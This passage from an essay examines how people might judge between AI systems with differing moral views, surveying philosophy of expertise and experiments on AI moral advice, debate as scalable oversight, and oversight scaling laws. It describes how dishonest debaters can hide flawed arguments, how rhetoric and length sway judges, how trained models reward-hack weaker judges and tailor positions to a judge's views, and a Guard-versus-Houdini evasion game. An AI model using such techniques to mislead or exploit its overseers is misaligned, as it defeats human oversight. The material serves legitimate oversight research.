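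Levy objects that novices cannot tell whether experts are independent enough. Good scientists rely on one another constantly, so some dependence is healthy, and it takes expertise in a field to know how much is too much. People who deny climate change exploit this difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink. AI may be an easier case in one respect, because developers' records and public family trees can show which models have a common parent, and reading them takes no moral insight. But these sources cannot show whether two unrelated models make the same moral mistake because both learnt it from human authors.

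### Examiners, interests and track records

Patients rarely assess a doctor's skill themselves, and look for a medical degree instead. Goldman counts degrees and other credentials as the judgments of meta-experts, people who can assess someone else's expertise. Professional philosophers are the obvious meta-experts for AI lineages, and Bentham's Bulldog proposed asking them. But Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever awards them. A totalist philosopher, for example, will probably think better of the totalist lineage. Levy adds that people who disagree about which experts to trust tend to disagree about which meta-experts to trust as well.

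The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory. If that theory is utilitarianism, for example, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian. On this view, nobody could certify a lineage as a moral expert without first deciding which theory is correct, which is what the judge hoped to learn from the lineage. Philosophers who disagree about theory could still certify expertise in the weaker sense, by testing whether a lineage knows the arguments and reasons well. Those tests would rule out incompetent lineages, but the judge would still have to choose among the competent ones.

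Using an AI as the examiner does not avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learnt from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It needed one definite answer per case and could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict its trainer's advice. The approval of an examiner trained this way would add nothing to its trainer's.

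An expert's interests and biases are often easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites an analysis of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader needs no knowledge of cancer to find out who paid for a study. Similarly, a judge could find out who trained an AI lineage and what they would gain from its success.

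However, this kind of evidence helps only when the rivals differ, and in a contest for influence every lineage or its maker has something to gain. A lineage that recommended its rival would be more credible for speaking against its own interest, unless it did so to win trust. Comparing the lineages would not reveal biases they all share, such as a prejudice learnt from human texts.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes mark an expert's past answers even if they could not have answered the questions themselves, because a statement can be esoteric (beyond a novice's ability to check) at one time and exoteric (within it) at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions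 right must know something that other people do not. Goldman makes the same point about repairs and medical treatments, because a novice can often see whether they worked.

Nothing comparable happens in ethics. If people created world B, they could count its 100 million inhabitants and measure their welfare, but they would still have to ask whether B was better than A. An excellent record of predicting the consequences of policies would be a good reason to believe a lineage's next prediction, but a lineage with terrible values might predict just as well. Similarly, in Levy's example of a car mechanic, a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but this is poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

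A judge might instead give a lineage credit for moral opinions that people later came to share. Someone who condemned slavery long before most people did looks like a moral expert now. But people would be giving credit for agreement with their own later values, and Carlsmith distrusts that kind of approval. A lineage with enough influence could also get a perfect record by persuading people to agree with it.

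Levy accepts that people use the kinds of evidence Goldman describes and that they can lead to knowledge, but he thinks they only extend trust people already have to new people and claims. On his account, people use credentials and consensus to find more sources like the ones they already trust, whether those are good or bad. He thinks such evidence does almost nothing for a novice who has no idea whom to believe or is already on the wrong side. This may be too pessimistic about drug trials, where learning who paid for a study can change a sceptic's mind, but it seems about right for ethics, where people cannot check afterwards whether they chose well.

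### The credentials problem

Cholbi had earlier argued that people who need a moral expert can never identify one. He called this the credentials problem, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. Recognising correct moral advice, or good reasons for it, takes moral expertise.
3. People who have moral expertise do not need a moral expert's advice.
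4. The people who need a moral expert therefore cannot recognise one.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, rejects the third step because nearly everyone has some moral understanding and could use more, whereas Cholbi treats people as either complete novices or experts. Nguyen imagines a friend, Samantha, who takes moments to reach moral conclusions that take him a month. When he has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can sensibly rely on her. Another friend, Jed, has good moral judgment in general and notices racial insensitivity that Nguyen misses. Nguyen can trust Jed about a Halloween costume because he has seen Jed judge well in areas they both understand.

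Cholbi could reply that Nguyen is a non-expert deferring to an expert when he relies on Jed. Cholbi says the same of a lawyer who hires another lawyer because she is too close to her own case. But he would then be conceding that someone who lacks expertise on one moral question can use what they know about other moral questions to choose an adviser, which is what matters to the judge.

The judge could try this with AI lineages by checking their views on promises and cruelty before trusting them on population ethics. But familiar cases may not distinguish the lineages, because the totalist and critical-level lineages could agree about every promise and act of cruelty and still disagree about worlds A and B.

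It is harder to explain how anyone could recognise a moral adviser as better than themselves. A judge who rates advisers by agreement will mark down a more knowledgeable adviser wherever it corrects the judge. Nguyen answers with the example of Scott, an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered opinions. Nguyen usually ends up agreeing after thinking over Scott's arguments. Because he finds that the better arguments usually come from Scott, he has reason to think Scott is the greater expert.

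A lineage could impress a human judge in the same way. But the method works only for arguments the judge can follow, so it may fail for a lineage whose best arguments no person can follow. Someone a lineage had manipulated might also describe the experience just as Nguyen describes his conversations with Scott.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen thinks the real danger is that mistakes in choosing experts can compound. He divides subjects into obvious ones, where outsiders can see whether the experts succeed, and subtle ones, where they cannot. Aeronautical engineering is obvious, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. A subtle subject with no such connection to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where only experts can evaluate other experts. Nguyen considers ethics one of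 the most likely cognitive islands, though he does not try to prove that it is one.

On a cognitive island, a subject in which it takes expertise to recognize an expert, people choose advisers using their own judgment, and the advisers then shape that judgment. Someone whose moral sense is roughly sound will tend to find good advisers and improve. An enraged racist will pick other racists as advisers and become worse. Nguyen calls this result a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that people can fall into one without laziness or bad faith, while conscientiously checking their opinions with those they have most reason to trust.

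The same could happen to an honest institution that has to judge between AI lineages. Suppose a board leans slightly towards the total view. It finds the totalist lineage's advice a little wiser than the rival's, so it consults that lineage more often. After a few years of good totalist arguments, the board is confident that the totalist lineage is better and asks it to help design the next generation. This is progress if the total view is correct, but if it is wrong, the board has made its original error much worse through steps that each looked reasonable.

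As one remedy, Nguyen considers listening to everyone equally instead of selecting advisers. He cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this led people towards the truth only if those who were right were also more confident. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. The remedy would work poorly with AI lineages, because developers can train a model to sound as confident or as doubtful as they like.

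A judge who chooses for other people also has to convince them that the choice was fair. Nguyen discusses Sarah McGrath's point that ethics has no equivalent of an eye test that all sides would accept as showing whose moral vision is good. He distinguishes this problem from the credentials problem. A person might privately find an excellent moral adviser, but a society needs a "public licence", a method of evaluating experts that nearly everyone accepts. He thinks ethics cannot have one while it remains an island and people disagree about it as much as they do, since conservatives and liberals would license different experts.

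That conclusion seems right for choosing the best lineage, but too strong for rejecting the worst. Cholbi observes that almost everyone is aware of the moral presumptions against deceiving and injuring people, and in favour of keeping promises. People who disagree about nearly everything else could therefore agree, without a moral expert's help, to disqualify a lineage that lies and harms people whenever it likes.

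### Is it wrong to defer about ethics?

Even if people could identify a moral expert, many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking moral views from someone else. A driver can believe that a car needs a new belt simply because the mechanic says so, but it seems odd to believe that euthanasia is wrong simply because a friend says so. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called such moral deference unacceptable, off-putting and fishy. Giving an AI lineage a large say over the future would be moral deference on an enormous scale.

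One explanation of why moral deference seems odd is that people ought to make up their own minds about ethics. Another is that moral experts are hard to identify, in which case deferring to one would be fine once someone had identified them. The most basic objection, according to *A plea for moral deference*, is that there is no moral expertise to defer to. Cases like Samantha's make this hard to believe, since some people plainly see moral considerations faster or more clearly than others.

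Defenders of deference can also point to the people a decision affects. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to override a patient's wishes, and knows that a colleague makes fewer moral mistakes in such cases. If she insists on her own judgment, she exposes the patient to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of her independence. The same reasoning would support deferring to a lineage that people knew to be morally wiser. But it doesn't help them identify that lineage, and Nguyen's argument suggests that badly mistaken people would defer to the wrong one.

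### What a proof checker can confirm

Mathematics shows how much difference an independent check can make. Nguyen lists number theory among the subtle subjects, because he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. A proof checker can tell them apart. It is a computer program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or earlier steps. This works even if the proof is thousands of pages long and was written by a superhuman AI that nobody trusts. People need only trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means. The checker thus turns what Goldman calls an esoteric question into an exoteric one.

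Nobody has a checker for values. A proof checker could verify that a moral argument's conclusion follows from its premises, which can be enough in mathematics, but the judge also has to know which premises to believe. The totalist lineage could take the total view as its premise and prove by arithmetic that B is better than A. The checker would accept that proof, and it would also accept the critical-level lineage's proof that A is better, which starts from a different premise.

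Formal checking could still help by exposing contradictions. A proof that a lineage's stated principles cannot all be true would show that it must give one up, though not which. Ordinary people can run simpler tests. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models' moral verdicts could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". No sensible moral view makes right and wrong depend on labels, so a judge can count this against a model without a moral theory. Passing the test is much weaker evidence in a model's favour, since lineages with very different values could all pass.

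### What ratings of moral advice measure

When researchers have asked people to compare moral advice from AI with advice from humans, the AI has done well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or was not wrong. Some actions were serious, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, while others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. Two trained raters had picked the other as the best of the answers from 68 philosophy undergraduates, based partly on how much the raters agreed with each answer.

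The participants did not yet know that an AI was involved, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, and agreed with them more often. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. The margins were modest. The median participant favoured GPT-4 in three more pairs than the student on intelligence, and in only one more on virtue. The participants later said, on average, that computers were fairly unlikely ever to surpass humans in moral intelligence.

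Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Most said they had recognised the chatbot by its word choice and the length of its answers. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. These features may also have influenced the ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's apparent advantage to style.

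Undergraduates are not moral experts, so other researchers chose a philosopher for the comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

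An early version of the paper concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. The published title is more cautious and refers only to perceived expertise.

Laypeople might miss flaws that a specialist would notice, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. All of them judged GPT-4's and Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas from the column without knowing who had written which. The researchers had shown GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. People found the two sources about equally useful when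 they rated each answer separately, but picked GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time when they had to choose between two. The specialists chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 17 of them took part, too few to establish a preference.

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 members of the public into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas, and wanted advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second read the AI's and the human expert's answers, labelled by author, and judged the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third read the same answers without labels and judged the AI's more useful in 53.7 per cent. The first group's result is hard to compare with the others because its question was worded differently. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the difference between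 them came from the labels. Knowing who wrote the advice may be a legitimate reason to trust it more or less, but it doesn't change the quality of the advice.

None of these experiments could show that the AI's advice was right, because nobody had a correct answer to compare it with. Meincke and colleagues call GPT-4's advice expert-level, but they measured quality by how useful people found it and which answer they preferred, so the raters could not be wrong by that measure. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not separate the substance of the advice from its smooth and persuasive delivery. Developers often use human ratings to train models, so a high rating may show only that a model has learnt what people like to hear.

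These dilemmas make high ratings easier to earn than they would be for a superhuman lineage. Readers write to "The Ethicist" about matters such as infidelity and unattended beach gear, and most people already have some idea of what good advice on them sounds like. An adviser that had better moral judgment than its readers might get low ratings because its advice horrified them, much as a good future might horrify Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

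## Does it help a weaker judge to hear stronger systems argue?

The people who rated GPT-4's moral advice read answers that nobody had challenged. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and each can challenge the other. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. Levy doubted that novices could learn much from watching experts argue, since a bad rebuttal can sound as convincing as a good one. Supporters of debate think the format can favour the truth even when the judge understands the subject far less than the debaters do.

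### How a debate should work

Suppose a judge asks a question that is too hard for them, and a system called Alice answers it. Alice backs her answer with several smaller claims, and an opposing system, Bob, picks the one he thinks is false. Alice defends that claim with still smaller ones, Bob picks one of those, and they continue until they reach a claim the judge can check. Whoever is right about that claim wins the whole debate. Developers who use debate for training reward the winner, so both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

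The judge has little to check even when the full argument is very large. If each claim rests on ten others and the debate runs for six rounds, the argument has a million claims at its lowest level, and the judge has to check only one of them.

The case for debate depends on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If Alice's answer is false, something she uses to support it must be false too, or must fail to support it, and Bob can point this out. Alice then needs further claims to support the faulty one, and at least one of these will also be faulty. Eventually she is defending a falsehood simple enough for the judge to recognise. If her answer is true, Bob never finds a false claim to attack. Theorists have proved that a judge with little time can use debates to get correct answers to problems far too large for the judge to solve. But the proof assumes debaters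 with unlimited computing power, as Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update*.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find her mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

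Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to code-breakers. An honest debater can prove that it has smaller factors with a test that does not reveal them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it has factors. In the physics debates, however, they could not tell dishonest arguments from honest ones by their form.

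They also describe how to build such an argument. The dishonest debater chooses many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,024. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but nobody knows which one it is.

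Honest experts can also struggle to convince a weaker judge. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often know things from experience that they cannot turn into a reasonably short argument whose every step a layperson can check. Nguyen's friend Samantha, who quickly sees what is right, might well lose a debate to someone with a worse view but a clearer argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes robustness a rule of the debate. In its example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If no majority supports it, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she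 counts as supporting it. Her opponent, Bob, then has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of those papers at random. If he checks twenty, the chance that he finds no error is at most about three in a thousand.

Now suppose Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper would overturn her majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

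Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. If ρ never exceeds 4, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim in each round, and at least a one in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of following the falsehood down through five rounds. He would therefore need about a thousand debates to catch her, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 branches at every step.

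Honesty is each debater's best strategy under these rules, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that only gives answers. But training may not produce the results the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use an earlier protocol designed for the same problem, and the incentives went wrong even though the rewards followed the theory's assumptions.

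A judge of AI lineages could use the sampling method on a claim such as "two-thirds of this lineage's past decisions were fair", if they can recognise a fair decision. The method works much less well on a long chain of moral reasoning, because one false premise can invalidate the whole argument. A lineage with a correct but fragile moral argument would lose under these rules.

### The first experiments

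Julian Michael, who led some of the early tests with human judges, describes their design in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The judges answered questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they had not read. The debaters had read it and could show the judges certified quotations. Michael's team compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. The consultant had a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges did better with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in consultancies between humans arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

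Results from those years were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that short debates did not help judges in 2022, and that in a 2023 study by Michael's team, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from language models, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study in which the judge clearly did better when models were trained to debate.

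Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The researchers admit that consultancy is easy to beat, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

They also let the AI systems choose what to argue for, as real lineages presumably would. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

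### 507 human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, rather than on a text hidden from them. The ten topics included nuclear fusion and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. Each of the 507 participants first picked which of two general statements they thought was true, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with the false belief.

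The judges then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The copies did not know what the judge believed. In one debate, the first copy argued that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other copy argued that the government had merely funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

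| What the judges did | Size | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after reading a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after reading a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

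Of the 92 judges in the first row, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The debate corrected 19 of them and misled four. Consultancy, in which judges heard only one side, corrected 16 and misled 18, yet it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than debate produced.

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but it did not make these people good judges. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. Most judges who began with the false general belief still chose the wrong specific statement after reading the debate. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with so few people, a final gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The rise in the third row was not significant either.

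Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Across the debate group and people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3 per cent of judgments were right. Judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only about a quarter of these judgments, but 75 per cent of those were right.

After the experiments, the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate but never met, and counted their votes, sometimes giving more weight to confident judges. If each of three judges is independently right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 42.5 per cent when *p* is 0.45 and 64.8 per cent when *p* is 0.6. A vote therefore exaggerates whichever way the judges already lean. This helps explain why the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 19 points while the accuracy of the individuals in the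 groups rose by only 13. On a moral question where most people share the same prejudice, voting would exaggerate it.

Carro and colleagues also had groups discuss the debates. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent after people read the debate and 62.2 per cent after they talked it over.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent, whereas people with false beliefs had improved from 20 to 44 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, since the model may have been following its instructions.

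Adding more AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so minority judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. The mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, which may have contributed. Either way, a judge who wants AI advisers to check one another has a further reason to avoid using copies of the same model.

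The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Someone who has forgotten Concorde can change their mind as soon as a debater mentions it. The judge of the totalist and critical-level lineages already has all the figures for worlds A and B, but still does not know which world is better.

### Verdicts that follow the rhetoric

Both debaters in that experiment were copies of one model with the same instructions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers had often blamed. Both debaters had the same facts and could not invent any.

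The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices. Some speeches put a misleading emphasis on an early piece of information, which psychologists call anchoring. Others were longer than necessary, used impressive jargon or relied on logical fallacies. The researchers did this sometimes for the debater who was right and sometimes for the one who was wrong. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one, with a bonus for naming the real culprit.

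On average, the rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result applies to rhetoric selected for its effect, which is the kind one would expect from systems trained to win.

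Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each of the four stories had a fixed order, and the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier to solve.

When asked afterwards, only 30 per cent of people correctly identified the side that had used a rhetorical device. They had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges, so training people to spot rhetoric might help. People who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on other things, such as motive, but people judging moral claims have no physical evidence to check.

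These results are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues, because debate can help people on average and still reward tricks. If both sides used the tricks equally well, the effects might roughly cancel out. A lineage that used them would have an advantage over one that refused to, which is the kind of advantage Hendrycks expects less scrupulous systems to have.

### When weak judges benefit

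AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to vary the conditions and see when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models solve programming problems and grid puzzles while weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. Their version of debate added a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when they heard only the model that had proposed the solution in three of five pairings of models, and the critic made no difference in the other two.

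In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection rather than check it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that these differences explain the improvement. If a critic identifies an input on which a program fails, the judge can test that input. Replies and counter-replies had no measurable effect, so nearly all of the improvement came from a single independent critique.

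A superhuman lineage could easily meet the first condition by being a better critic of moral arguments than any person. The second would be harder to meet, because the judge needs some way to check the criticism. If a critic says that an argument contradicts itself, the judge may be able to see that it does, but the judge would have only the critic's word that an argument gives too little weight to future people. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond tasks that a program can verify. They cite work by Joshua Engels and others in which oversight failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

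In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a collaborative alternative to debate. Two AI experts who disagreed looked for the premise or reasoning step behind their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. On expert-level exam questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent with ordinary debate. But when the experts agree, the judge nearly always follows them, so the outcome depends mainly on the experts, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and competent. If two lineages persuaded each other of the same moral mistake, the judge would probably accept it too.

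### Training by debate

Irving and his colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems to be honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model gradually learnt to exploit the judge's errors. Its rewards went up while its answers got worse, which researchers call reward hacking. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learnt. Its best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that learnt from the correct answers.

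The researchers had to restrain the critic to get this result. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but also kept the critic from making more careful points. The researchers think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take precautions like this.

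They could see the exploitation because mathematics has correct answers. They list value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate, and note that developers cannot easily measure accuracy on these tasks to decide when to stop training. If a model learnt to win moral debates by exploiting its judge, the developers might see only that it was winning more debates.

### Debates about values

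Almost all experiments on debate use questions with ground truth, a known correct answer that lets researchers score judgments. Carro and colleagues explain that without it, an experiment could show that a debate had changed people's minds, but not that it had improved their judgments. Politically charged questions can have correct answers too, and Salman Rahman and colleagues have tested debates on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. But a judge who can overcome a political bias about a fact may still be unable to settle a dispute about values.

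The same team (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had already tried questions without known answers in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion and kept the 145 on which four AI models gave consistent answers. They recorded each model's own view, then had the models debate one another before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because there were no correct answers to score against, they measured how often each debater won.

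Models did better when arguing for the view they had given beforehand. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for something one does not believe. That would help a judge catch a lineage that was only pretending to hold a view. But a totalist lineage arguing for the total view and a critical-level rival arguing for its own view would both be sincere, so both would have this advantage, even though at least one would be wrong if there is a moral truth.

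However, when another AI model compared single arguments without knowing where they came from, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scored arguments on quality might therefore reward the less sincere ones.

Before some debates, the researchers also described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. A lineage that knew its judge's moral opinions might do the same, and the judge would then be comparing values the lineages had presented to suit those opinions.

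Debating skill strongly affected who won. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 per cent of its debates, and it could not have done so by having better positions to defend, because every model in this part of the experiment argued both sides of every question. If the totalist lineage were the better debater, the total view could win for the same reason. In the tests with human judges, both debaters were copies of one model, so neither side had this advantage.

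The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that it relied heavily on its prior beliefs. Some moral positions may also be easier to defend, and without ground truth the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Debate could still help with moral choices that depend on facts. Suppose the judge believes people in world B would have a welfare of 5, but one lineage shows in a debate that their welfare would be 11. The critical-level lineage would then value B at 100 million × (11 − 10), or 100 million, which is more than the 80 million it gives A. Both lineages would prefer B, so the judge would no longer have to decide between them in this case.

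If the lineages agree on all the facts, a debate would quickly reach their disagreement, which is whether the critical level is above or below about 4.1. This question is shorter than the original but no easier to answer, whereas breaking a mathematical problem into smaller parts eventually produces something easy to check. Each lineage could attack the other with an uncomfortable example, as in the story of Anna and Ben, who heard the same two arguments in a different order and reached opposite conclusions.

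Judges can test for that kind of instability without knowing the right answer. In the 2025 experiment, the AI judge usually favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. Carro and colleagues therefore also ran debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and the judge saw their arguments in both orders. A human institution could show the arguments to different people in different orders and check whether their verdicts differed. It could also have each lineage defend the other's values, to separate the strength of a view from the skill of its defender.

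If the total view won every debate, whichever lineage defended it and whichever spoke first, that would be some evidence that people would endorse it on reflection, though the debates might cover only a small part of what people would need to consider. A moral realist would still want to know why such a reliably persuasive view should also be true.

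## Can AI assistants extend human judgement to much stronger systems?

In the programming and puzzle experiments, a critic helped weak judges when the judges could check its claims. People may be unable to check the claims superhuman lineages make about each other, so they might ask an AI assistant to check those claims for them. The assistant would need to be capable enough to follow the lineages' arguments, and someone would then have to check the assistant.

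Many researchers hope to avoid this problem by working in small steps. People start with an assistant only slightly more capable than themselves, because they can still catch most of its mistakes. Once they trust it, they use it to help test a stronger assistant, and so on until the latest assistant is nearly as capable as the lineages. The capability gap, the difference in ability between the judge and the system being judged, is then small at every step, even though the total gap between people and the lineages is large.

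### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this hope. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini, which tries to get something past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, as chess federations do. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

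1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).

The Guard wins 50 per cent of the time when the scores are equal, 24 per cent when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

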